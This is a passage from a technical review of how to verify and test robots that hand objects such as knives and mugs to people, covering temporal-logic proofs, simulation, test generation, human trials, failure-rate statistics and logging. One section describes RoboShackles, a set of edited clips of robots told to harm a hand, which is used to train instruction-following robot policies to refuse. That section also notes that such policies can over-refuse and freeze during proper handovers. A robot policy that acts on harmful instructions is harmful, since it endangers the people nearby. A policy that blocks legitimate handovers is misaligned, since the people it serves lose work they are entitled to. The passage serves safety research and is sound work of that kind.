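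Zhang and colleagues also conclude that affordance failures predict people's ratings better than overall success does, but their figures give this little support. Contact-Handover had the second-lowest rate of affordance failures (4.2%) and the worst safety rating, while FC-Handover had the highest rate (9.2%) and the second-best safety rating. The study compared only four methods, which is too few for almost any pattern to be convincing.

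Intent-Handover ranked first in both simulation and real-world tests. It appears to be the benchmark team's own method, since the paper cites a source for each of the other three but not for this one. The team also had to adapt a competing method, Handover-VA, to aim opposite the palm instead of at its usual target, the midpoint between robot and person. The result may still be right, but the benchmark and the earlier Intent-Handover experiments are best treated as one body of evidence. A second laboratory should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the ranking.

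### Proving that the robot never lets go too early

Formal verification is meant to cover every case within a simplified model, rather than the sample of cases tested in simulation. The designer describes the robot and the receiver as a finite set of states, with rules for moving between them. Software called a model checker then checks every sequence of states that the rules allow. If a requirement can fail, the model checker can usually produce a sequence in which it does.

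The designer has to write the requirement in a form that the software can check. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (2020) notes that researchers in the field had not often formalised what counts as correct behaviour. For "never release unless the person is ready", a designer can use temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic:

G(not ready → not release)

G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if … then". A robot that never lets go would satisfy this perfectly, so the designer needs a second requirement:

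G(ready → F release)

F means "now or at some later moment". The first formula rules out false releases and the second rules out the robot holding on forever, provided that "ready" means the person has a firm grasp and is trying to take the object.

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) checked both requirements for a humanoid robot that hands over parts of a table during assembly. The robot treats a person as ready if they are looking at the object, have a hand on it and are pulling gently. It uses motion tracking for the first two and detects the pull from small changes in the position of its own fingers. It lets go only if all three readings are positive.

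Their model contained about 300 lines of code. The model checker gave a probability of 1.0 that the robot never hands over the object to someone who isn't ready. But the researchers had modelled a person who never gets distracted and whose gaze, pull and hand position are always right. They had also set the sensors' false-positive rate to zero, because no false positives had occurred in their experiments. Either assumption alone would have guaranteed the result.

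| Receiver in the model | Sensors never report readiness wrongly | Sensors sometimes report readiness wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Always ready | No early release | No early release |
| Sometimes not ready | No early release | Early release possible |

Suppose that in 10% of handovers a cook looks away while a knuckle presses on the handle, so that the hand is on the object and the robot detects a force. Only the gaze reading then prevents a release. If, in 5% of these cases, the gaze sensor wrongly reports that the cook is looking, which was Webster and colleagues' first guess at the error rate, the robot drops the knife in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of all handovers. With no change to the robot, the probability that a handover meets the requirement falls from 1 to 0.995, or one dropped knife in 200 handovers.

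Webster and colleagues chose to study a typical case, in which the person knows the robot and wants the handover to succeed. They point out that other settings could represent someone who is tired or losing interest.

The definition of "ready" is also weak. A cook who watches the knife while pressing a palm against the handle might pass all three checks without holding it. The robot would let go, the knife would fall and the formula would still be true. For a knife, "ready" should mean that the receiver has a firm grasp. The model then needs separate variables for the hand's actual state and the sensor readings, and must allow them to differ.

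### What the simulator and the real trials added

Webster and colleagues also ran 500 simulated handovers and 100 real ones. None of the real trials tested the requirement about early release, because the person was ready every time. The ten participants had practised until they succeeded three times in a row, and the researchers had told them to try to succeed.

In the simulation, the check for early release ran 53 times, and the robot passed each time. But the programmers had written "the person is ready" as "the sensors report that the person is ready". The simulated person was always ready, and the sensors missed the pull 32 times and the hand's position 21 times, a total of 53. So the check seems to have run only when the person was ready but the sensors failed to detect it. The robot got a perfect score for not releasing too early in both the formal model and the simulation, but neither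 seems to have included a situation in which it could have released too early.

The methods were more informative about the overall success rate, because their results disagreed at first. The formal model gave almost 100%, the simulator 80% and the real trials 88%. The simulated robot dropped far too many objects before reaching the person, and the researchers reduced these drops by correcting the simulator's physical settings. The error in the formal model was subtler. The sensor failure rates had been measured per handover, but the model applied them to each reading and let the robot keep reading until it timed out after 100 seconds, so a sensor that missed 7% of readings would almost certainly succeed within a few tries.

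After these corrections, the simulator gave 87.8% and the formal model 88.0%. The second figure is the product of four success rates, for the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the motion-planning software:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.980 × 0.998 = 0.880

The first three rates came from the same real trials that the model was supposed to match, and the researchers had also tuned the simulator to those trials, so the close agreement is weak evidence that 88% is right. The disagreements were more useful because each one revealed a mistake that the researchers would have missed with a single method.

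The simulator also revealed a software crash that occurred once in 500 runs and never in the real trials. If the robot crashed while it and the cook were holding the same knife, the cook could be left pulling on a closed gripper. In 20 of 98 real trials, the robot broke its speed limit while returning to its starting position. The formal model could not have shown this because it contained no speeds or distances.

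### Generating tests that reach the release

The obvious way to simulate receivers who aren't ready is to make the simulated person act at random. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) tried this on the same robot in *Coverage-Driven Verification*, using a floating head and hand as the person. They borrowed the method from microchip design, where engineers generate tests automatically and record which requirements and lines of code the tests have covered.

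The robot never let go of the object in 100 random tests, or in another 100 in which the person activated it correctly at the start and then acted at random. For a release, the person has to activate the robot, wait for its signal, answer that they are ready and then satisfy all three sensors. Random actions rarely produce this sequence. None of the 200 tests ran the part of the program that opens the gripper, so the absence of early releases did not show that this part was safe.

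The researchers then used a model checker to generate sequences of events that would exercise each requirement. To turn these into tests, they kept the person's part of each sequence and filled in details such as head angle at random. Three of the four tests reached the release, and the fourth checked that the robot held on when it should. The random tests were still useful because they revealed a case nobody had planned for, in which the person activated the robot very late.

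Araiza-Illan and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and wrote the release requirements in terms of what the robot senses. Their tests could therefore show that the program responds to sensor readings as required, but not that the readings describe the person accurately. A designer working on a knife handover could use the same model-checking technique to search for any sequence that ends with the gripper open and no firm grasp. If the model includes a hand that touches the handle without gripping it, the search may well find the case in which the distracted cook's knuckle touches the handle and the robot releases the knife. The designer can then test that sequence with a real robot and a blunt knife.

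Marra and colleagues used some of their live trials to test for a suspected weakness, that a policy might mistake the yielding of the robot's own arms for a pull. In these trials, the robot bent forward to follow a person who was stepping back, sometimes before the person had touched the box, and the person pulled only afterwards. A policy that relied on the robot's own movement would be likely to let go too soon.

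### Building the robot from its requirements

Instead of programming a robot and then checking it, a designer can write the requirements first and have software work out the movements. Kshirsagar, Kress-Gazit and Hoffman, in *Specifying and Synthesizing Human-Robot Handovers*, did this with signal temporal logic, which can express distances and deadlines. Their requirement for the release is, in simplified form:

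G(object shared → F within *t* seconds, gripper open)

The designer chooses *t*. At each time step, the software searches for a series of movements that meets all the requirements, has the robot make the first one, and then plans again. If it can't find such a series, the robot stops.

Whether this requirement is safe depends on what "shared" means. For a robot with a force sensor, Kshirsagar and colleagues define an object as shared when the robot's part of the load lies between two thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 10% and 90%, and a cook's forearm pushes up on a 4-newton knife with a force of 1.6 newtons. The robot is now carrying 60% of the weight, so the knife counts as shared and the gripper must open within *t* seconds. The robot can meet the requirement only by dropping the knife.

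The proof is valid because the robot satisfies the formula. The designer would have to replace "shared" in the formula with "the receiver has a firm grasp" and require the gripper to stay closed otherwise. The robot would then need a way to measure the grasp, such as the small test movements that Li and colleagues use.

The guarantees about timing also depend on the receiver. The software predicts where the person's hand will go by extending its recent movement, and Kshirsagar and colleagues state that the robot will meet its deadlines "as long as the human behavior allows for it". They tested the reaching phase in simulation, using recordings of people giving objects, with the robot as the receiver. With a speed limit of 1 metre per second, the robot could reach the hand within two seconds in 91.4% of cases. With half that limit, it could do so in 2.9% of cases within two seconds and 97.1%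 within four. A robot with both a low speed limit and a short deadline may therefore be able to meet the deadline with very few people.

### Better models of the receiver

The most cautious model would let the receiver do anything at any moment. A proof would then cover every receiver the model can describe, which is the worst-case test W from earlier. But the robot could hardly ever pass, because a receiver who can do anything may never take the knife, and may press on the handle in whatever way fools the sensors. The designer therefore has to rule out some behaviour, and should state the restriction alongside the result. For example, if the result is "never lets go too early, provided that nobody leans on the handle", a kitchen manager can check that condition and perhaps enforce it.

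A middle option is to model the receiver from evidence about people and leave the rest of the receiver's behaviour unspecified. In *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016) start from an existing model of human behaviour that scores each action a person could take in each situation. They automatically convert it into a form that a model checker can use, and they leave the person's behaviour open where the scores don't settle it. The software then looks for the robot's best policy by treating the interaction as a two-player game.

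The model grows quickly with added detail because each new feature of the receiver multiplies the number of states. With five levels of attention, five kinds of grip and 20 hand positions, the receiver alone has 500 possible states, before anything about the robot is added. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) includes human physiology in its model and avoids the problem by using many random simulations to estimate the probability that a requirement holds. This method can miss rare failures. If a robot never drops the knife in 3,000 independent runs, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000, and that figure applies only to receivers who behave as the model does.

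*Automatic Synthesis of Human Motion from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes a way to generate a range of human motions from a description of the task. A benchmark like R2HandoverSim could use these motions instead of its frozen hand. Zhang and colleagues plan to add moving hands and receivers that respond to the robot. But for judging a release, simulating how fingers close on the handle, slip or let go matters more than simulating a realistic reach.

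### Telling a handover from an attack

Large policies that take instructions in ordinary language raise a different problem, because someone may tell the robot to hurt a person. Researchers can't teach robots not to stab people by filming other robots doing it. Sinha and colleagues point out that even collecting data on how to behave safely in dangerous situations may put people at risk.

*RoboShackles* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) creates clips of dangerous robot behaviour by editing ordinary videos of robot arms at work. For scenes that threaten a hand, software takes the first frame and replaces the object that the robot is about to move with a cutting tool. If nobody is in the frame, it also replaces the object's destination with an open, empty human hand. A video generator then produces a clip of the robot doing harm. The dataset has 7,200 dangerous clips, including some of other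 hazards such as fire and falling objects. The researchers set aside 1,200 for testing and combined the rest with 6,000 ordinary demonstrations for training.

In a dangerous scene, the only correct response is to stay still. A model fails if any of the first six numbers in its planned action exceeds 0.01 at any step. Ten of the 13 models failed every time, which shows that they hardly ever refused to act. They did not necessarily try to stab anyone, because backing away from the hand or turning the blade aside would also count as a failure.

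Training on the clips cut one model's overall failure rate from 98.9% to 9.7%, and from 96.5% to 0.5% in the scenes with a hand. The model also became somewhat worse at harmless tasks. On one simulated robot, its success rate fell from 46.9% to 43.8%.

A robot holding a knife near an open, empty hand could be about to stab someone or to hand a waiting cook the knife. The safe half of the training data consists of ordinary demonstrations, and Yin and colleagues describe no set of proper knife handovers to contrast with the attacks. If few of the ordinary demonstrations show a blade near a hand, a model could do well just by learning to freeze whenever both are present. The robot would then avoid stabbing the cook but never hand over the knife. If it froze with the cook's fingers already around the handle, the result would be a false hold.

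Several cues could separate the two cases, though a model that sees only the first frame and the instruction would miss some of them.

| Cue | Proper handover | Attack | Available at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The cook asks for the knife | Someone tells the robot to cut the hand | Yes |
| Part in the gripper | The blade | Usually the handle | Usually |
| Direction of the tip | Away from the hand | Towards the hand | Usually, but it can change |
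| Robot's movement | Slows and stops within reach | Carries on into the hand | No |
| Receiver's movement | Reaches for the handle | Pulls away, or has not noticed | No |

No single cue is enough to tell whether a robot's action is safe. A robot also holds a knife by the handle when it chops onions, and a polite request from one person doesn't make it safe to push a knife towards someone else who isn't looking.

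The same editing method could produce the missing examples. Researchers could film real handovers with a blunt plastic knife, edit in a steel blade, and make a second version of each clip with one cue changed, such as the direction of the tip. They could then report the share of attacks each model refuses and the share of proper handovers it completes. A robot that stops whenever it detects a blade near a hand would refuse every attack but complete none of the proper handovers.

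## Checking the policy with people

Anyone judging a handover robot needs to test it with people, because a real cook has opinions about when a knife should arrive and which way it should face, and acts on them, while a simulated cook has none. The tests can use a blunt dummy knife, or a mug of cold water instead of hot tea.

### Asking receivers what they expect

Before a trial, the tester can ask the receiver which way the object will face, when it will arrive and what will make the robot let go. The receiver can answer the first question by holding up a copy of the object, and the second by pressing a button after a practice start signal, at the moment they expect the object to arrive. The tester then compares the answers with what happens in the trial.

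| Question | Patient's answer | What the robot does | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way will the handle face? | To my right | Turns it to the patient's right | None |
| When will the mug arrive? | After 3 seconds | Arrives after 5 seconds | 2 seconds late |
| What will make the robot let go? | My saying "Go" | Lets go at a slight pull | Releases too early |

A late arrival is a nuisance, but an early release could spill the tea. The patient can see which way the handle points as the mug approaches, but a wrong belief about the release may not become apparent until the gripper opens.

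Asking the questions may make people more careful, because someone who has just predicted when the gripper will open will probably watch it. So the tester should ask the questions before only a random half of the trials and check whether the other half go worse.

No published handover study seems to have recorded all three expectations beforehand, though some have done something similar. Nukala and colleagues asked people after each delivery whether they thought they had taken the right cup, and compared their answers with the cups they took. Scheidemann and colleagues compared how the robot oriented the object with how the person grasped it.

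People differ in how they expect a robot to release an object. In *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) had 68 people with no experience of the robot each take eight objects from it. The robot held out each object in the same position, asked the person to take it, and opened its gripper when the pull reached 3 newtons, or after ten seconds if it never did. Some people pulled straight away. Others held the object and gradually pulled harder, and some just held on, in a few cases telling the robot to let go. The gripper didn't respond to speech, so those who spoke to it misunderstood how it worked, and asking them beforehand how they expected it to release would probably have revealed this.

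### Separating the robot's influence from the receiver's

If a handover goes badly, the tester needs to know whether it would have gone better with a different receiver or a different robot. This calls for a crossed design, in which several kinds of receiver each experience several robot behaviours.

A robot that reacts to people won't behave identically twice, so the tester can record its movements from one handover and replay them with other receivers. During a replay, the gripper opens at the recorded time whether or not anyone is holding the object, so the object should be soft or on a tether.

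*Got It?* (Langer, Legler and colleagues, 2024) came close to this design. Twenty blind or visually impaired people and 20 sighted people received a knife, a cup and a spanner from the same robot, both in mid-air and on a table. The robot always delivered to a fixed position because its hand-tracking software failed when people wore the face masks that pandemic rules required. Using a fixed position limited what the robot could do but made the comparison cleaner. After each handover, people rated how easy it was to get the object, from 1 to 10. These are the average ratings for successful handovers of the knife.

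| Where the robot delivered the knife | Blind or visually impaired | Sighted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In mid-air | 6.35 | 9.35 | 3.00 |
| On a table | 9.06 | 9.78 | 0.72 |

The problem appears only when the robot hands an object in mid-air to someone with impaired sight. A tester who recruited only sighted people would therefore miss it and conclude that the place of delivery hardly matters, while one who tried only table delivery would conclude the same about the receiver's sight.

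Experiments that vary the robot and keep the same receivers are more common. *Intent-Handover*, for example, switched off its grip constraints one at a time. In *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*, Leusmann, Felder and colleagues had 20 people give a bottle to a robot with five different reaction times, in an order that varied between people. Participants rated the timing on a scale from "too little" to "too much", so a designer can see which way to change it. The preferred reaction time, 3.38 seconds after a signal to begin, may not apply when the robot is the giver, but the method would.

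The same person may also take an object differently from one handover to the next. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, 48 of the 68 people changed how they took the object, and 27 of them switched between pulling and just holding on. The objects and the robot's spoken explanations varied too, so repetition may not be the only cause. Some people may also have learned that they could wait, because the robot released the object automatically after ten seconds. Whatever the cause, one good handover is weak evidence that the same person's next one will go well.

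### Trials in which the robot should hold on

If every receiver takes a firm grasp, a robot that opens at the slightest touch will pass every trial. The tester therefore needs "hold" trials, in which the robot should keep its grip while someone brushes the handle, pushes it from below, or grasps it and then lets go. In the experiment with touch sensors and a cardboard box, the best version of the robot wrongly let go in 12% of such trials.

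People acting out a mistake may not move like people making one, so some of these trials should use real distraction. The tester can phone the receiver as the robot arrives, or give them a task that keeps their back to it. *Compliant Blind Handover Control for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ferrari, Pupa and Secchi, 2024) describes a robot designed for workers who face away from it and concentrate on something else.

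The tester should report hold trials and release trials separately, because an average could conceal a robot's failure to hand anything over.

### What the measurements can miss

Each of the usual measurements leaves out something important.

| Measurement | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the object | How hard the receiver had to pull | Whether a hand or a forearm produced the force |
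| Drops | Some of the false releases | A false release followed by a lucky catch |
| Regrasping | An awkward grip or orientation | People who put up with a poor grip |
| Reaction time | How soon the receiver reached | Whether they were confident or just in a hurry |
| Workload and trust questionnaires | How the handover seemed to the receiver | Dangers the receiver didn't notice |
| Heart rate and skin conductance | Bodily arousal | The cause of the arousal |

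Video helps with the first two rows. The experts who judged grasps from Li and colleagues' recordings agreed at 0.803, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so such judgements seem reliable enough to use.

Ortenzi and colleagues proposed a minimum set of measurements so that laboratories could compare their robots. The set consists of the success rate, the handover time, the time the receiver takes to finish their task, and questions about fluency, trust and shared goals, such as whether people trusted the robot "to do the right thing at the right time". This is a sensible basis for comparing robots, but a safety test should also measure force, regrasping and perceived safety.

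Questionnaires can miss serious failures. Most of Nukala and colleagues' participants overlooked the robot that arrived silently, yet none of its ten average ratings differed significantly from those for a robot that made a sound. Trustworthiness, for instance, scored 3.46 out of 5 for the silent robot and 3.67 for the one with sound. With 24 participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but a designer could not have learned from the ratings alone that most people hadn't seen the robot.

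*Got It?* found almost no correlation between people's usability scores and their success rates (−0.006). Only six of the 220 handovers failed, so most people had the same success rate, which limits what the correlation can show.

Physiological signals don't depend on what people choose to report, but they are hard to interpret. *Can humanoid robots guide older adults while walking*, an article by movisens, the company whose sensors the researchers used, reports that older people responded positively to gentle contact from a robot that guided them as they walked. Their heart signals suggested slightly more stress, which could mean hidden anxiety or just the effort and novelty of walking with a robot. The skin's response usually takes a second or more to appear, so in a handover it can't show which part of a half-second release caused it. The tester should at least record the same person taking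 the same object from a table, to see how much arousal comes from reaching.

A receiver's fear depends on what they notice and believe, so it may not match the actual danger, which depends on things like where the blade is and whether anyone has hold of the handle. A cook who has taken a hundred knives from the robot without trouble may be relaxed enough to look away while reaching for the next one, and so be in more danger than on the first day. Someone else may be terrified of a slow, padded arm that is bringing them a soft toy. Fear still matters, because a frightened person may flinch, which is dangerous if the robot is holding something sharp.

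Combining the ratings with the expectation test helps find people who feel safe but are in danger. If someone says they felt perfectly safe but thought the robot would wait for them to say "Go", the tester should look closely at that handover even if nothing fell.

### Receivers with impaired sight or movement, and older people

Blind people have good reason to want a say in when the robot lets go, since they can't see whether the gripper is opening. In *I Let Go Now!*, Langer, Legler and colleagues (2022) developed a spoken dialogue for this, starting with interviews with 14 blind or visually impaired people. The robot says that it is holding a cup in front of the person's hand, handle first. It asks them to say "Go" when it may let go, answers "I'm letting go now", and opens its hand after finishing the sentence. The researchers also recommend that the robot warn people if an object is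 sharp, sticky or wet.

In *Got It?*, which used this dialogue, the sighted people received the object in all 110 of their handovers, and the blind and visually impaired people received it in 104 of their 110. Four of the six failures were robot errors, such as the robot losing its grip on the way. The other two were coordination failures during mid-air handovers, one with the knife and one with the spanner. As an example of such a failure, Langer and colleagues describe a person telling the robot to open its gripper before they have grasped the object.

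Two failures are too few to show that blind people are at greater risk, since two spread randomly over the 220 handovers would fall in the same group about half the time. But they do show a limit of voice control. Receivers say "go" when they believe they have a firm grasp, and they may be wrong. One participant found it hard to tell the metal gripper from the metal spanner by touch. A robot that hands over knives should therefore require both the word and a test of the grasp. A rubber cover on the gripper would also be a cheap improvement.

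When Langer and colleagues let the 20 blind and visually impaired people choose freely in the first three trials, the participants picked mid-air delivery about 82% of the time, perhaps because they were curious or expected it to be easier than it was. By the end, 18 of the 20 preferred to receive objects on the table, and some explained that they knew where to search there. A hospital that asked patients for their preference only on the first day could get the wrong answer.

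Direct delivery has some advantages over a table for some people. Choi and colleagues (2009) tested both methods with people who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles. *Got It?* reports that delivery to a table succeeded 97% of the time and took 4 minutes 39 seconds on average, while direct delivery succeeded 78% of the time and took 2 minutes 26 seconds. In Langer and colleagues' own experiment, the table was about a minute faster. The robots and procedures were too different to show which method is generally quicker. Direct delivery can also spare people some arm movement, which matters a great deal to someone who can barely lift their arm. The robot should therefore offer both.

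Nowak and colleagues (2022), in *Assistance to Older Adults with Comfortable Robot-to-Human Handovers*, tested a humanoid robot, Pepper, in a nursing home. Their software uses a camera and a mechanical model of the human arm to choose a handover area that suits the person and limits the effect of gravity on their arm. The robot's movements, the distance and the area all proved satisfactory with elderly residents. The study provides useful evidence about where to offer the object, but does not show when to let go of it.

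Many studies blindfold sighted people instead of recruiting blind ones. Li and colleagues did so partly to imitate visually impaired users and mechanics under a vehicle. Blindfolds are fine for early tests, but *Got It?* warns against relying on such substitutes in later evaluations, because disabled people have different knowledge and picture the task differently. For example, an adult who has been blind since birth has had decades of practice taking things from people without looking.

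Training can also change what receivers do. *CANINE* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coaches people to go through doorways with a robot guide dog. Blindfolded participants learned faster with it than with general instructions, and the improvement lasted for two weeks. An expert coach told the researchers that learners often understand the robot's signals but fail to carry out the right action. The same could easily happen in a handover, so a tester shouldn't assume that a patient who can repeat the instructions will follow them. If the robot is safe only with trained receivers, the test should include people who were trained some time ago.

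Nowak and colleagues' study took place in a nursing home, which is closer to everyday use than a laboratory, but it was still an experiment. Very few failure rates seem to have been published for robots that routinely hand objects to people, so a hospital that buys such a robot will have to collect much of the evidence itself.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot completes 600 handovers without a failure. The true failure rate could still be about 0.5%, because a robot with that rate would get through 600 independent trials without failing about 5% of the time:

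0.995^600 ≈ 0.05

This is the usual 95% upper limit, roughly 3 divided by the number of trials when none fail. At 50 handovers a day, a rate of 0.5% means an average of one failure every four days. Showing in the same way that the robot fails at most once a year would take about 55,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which is unlikely if the same people take part repeatedly. Someone with an unusual grip will use it in most of their trials, and if nobody in the test has that grip, more trials with the same people won't reveal any problem it causes.

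Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. *m* is the number of trials per person, and *r* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's) to 1 (always the same). With 30 people, 20 trials each and an *r* of 0.1, the 600 trials give as much information as 600/2.9, or about 207, independent trials.

| 600 handovers without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures at 50 handovers a day |
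|---|---|---|
| 600 people, one each | 0.5% | One every 4 days |
| 30 people, 20 each, *r* = 0.1 | 1.4% | One every 1.4 days |
| 30 people, 20 each, *r* = 1 | 9.5% | Nearly 5 a day |

The last row is too pessimistic for most robots. If people vary as much from one handover to the next as Khanna and colleagues found, repeated trials with the same person add information. But a test without failures gives no way to estimate *r*, so it is better to recruit more people than to run more trials with each person.

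An average failure rate can also hide who bears the risk. If the robot fails in 5% of handovers to people with weak hands, who receive a tenth of the objects, and never fails with anyone else, its overall rate is 0.5%. It still fails once every four days, always with someone who has weak hands. The tester should therefore set a minimum number of people for each group that will use the robot, and calculate a separate limit for each group.

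Hold trials test for false releases more efficiently than ordinary handovers do. Suppose that receivers touch the object misleadingly in one handover out of 50, or once a day, and that false releases happen only then. If the robot passes 600 independent hold trials, the upper limit on its false-release rate is 0.5% of misleading touches, or one false release every 200 days. It would take 30,000 ordinary handovers to establish the same limit. At the 12% error rate from the cardboard-box experiment, the robot would make a false release about every eight days. These figures depend on the estimate of one misleading touch a day, and they assume that the touches in the test are as difficult as those in real use.

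### What to log and when to stop

Once the robot is in use, its log should let an investigator reconstruct each release. For a few seconds before and after the gripper opens, the robot should save the forces, the positions of the gripper and the hand, the result of any grasp test, and anything the receiver said. It should also record the object, the software version, and whether the receiver dropped the object, regrasped it or needed a second hand. Hospitals will need rules about who can see these logs, particularly if they include video of patients.

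The robot should also log touches that it correctly responded to by holding on, because these show how often misleading contact happens. Staff should note when people refuse a handover or ask for the object to be put on the table instead, because if everyone who finds the robot difficult stops using it, the failure rate will fall even though the robot hasn't improved.

One false release of a sharp or hot object, or any contact between a blade and a person, even without an injury, is enough reason to stop direct handovers of that kind of object until someone has found the cause. For harmless objects such as wooden spoons, the hospital can set a limit on weekly drops. With 350 handovers a week and an accepted drop rate of 0.5%, it should expect 1.75 drops a week. If drops are independent, six or more would occur by chance in about 1% of weeks. If the true rate had risen to 2%, drops would reach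 a limit of six in about 70% of weeks.

The hospital should pause direct handovers after a sensor fault, a new gripper or a change to the policy, and repeat the hold trials before restarting. It should also repeat the trials before offering the robot to a group of patients the tests didn't include. During a pause, the robot may still be able to put objects on a table, if the fault doesn't affect that.

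If the pause comes while a patient is pulling on a mug and the robot can still move safely, the robot should ask the patient to let go, then put the mug down itself before refusing new requests. *I Let Go Now!* recommends letting users interrupt the robot's speech at any time, for example to make an emergency call. A blind person searching for a dropped object may get hurt on an obstacle, so *Got It?* recommends that the robot explain exactly what went wrong and be able to pick the object up.
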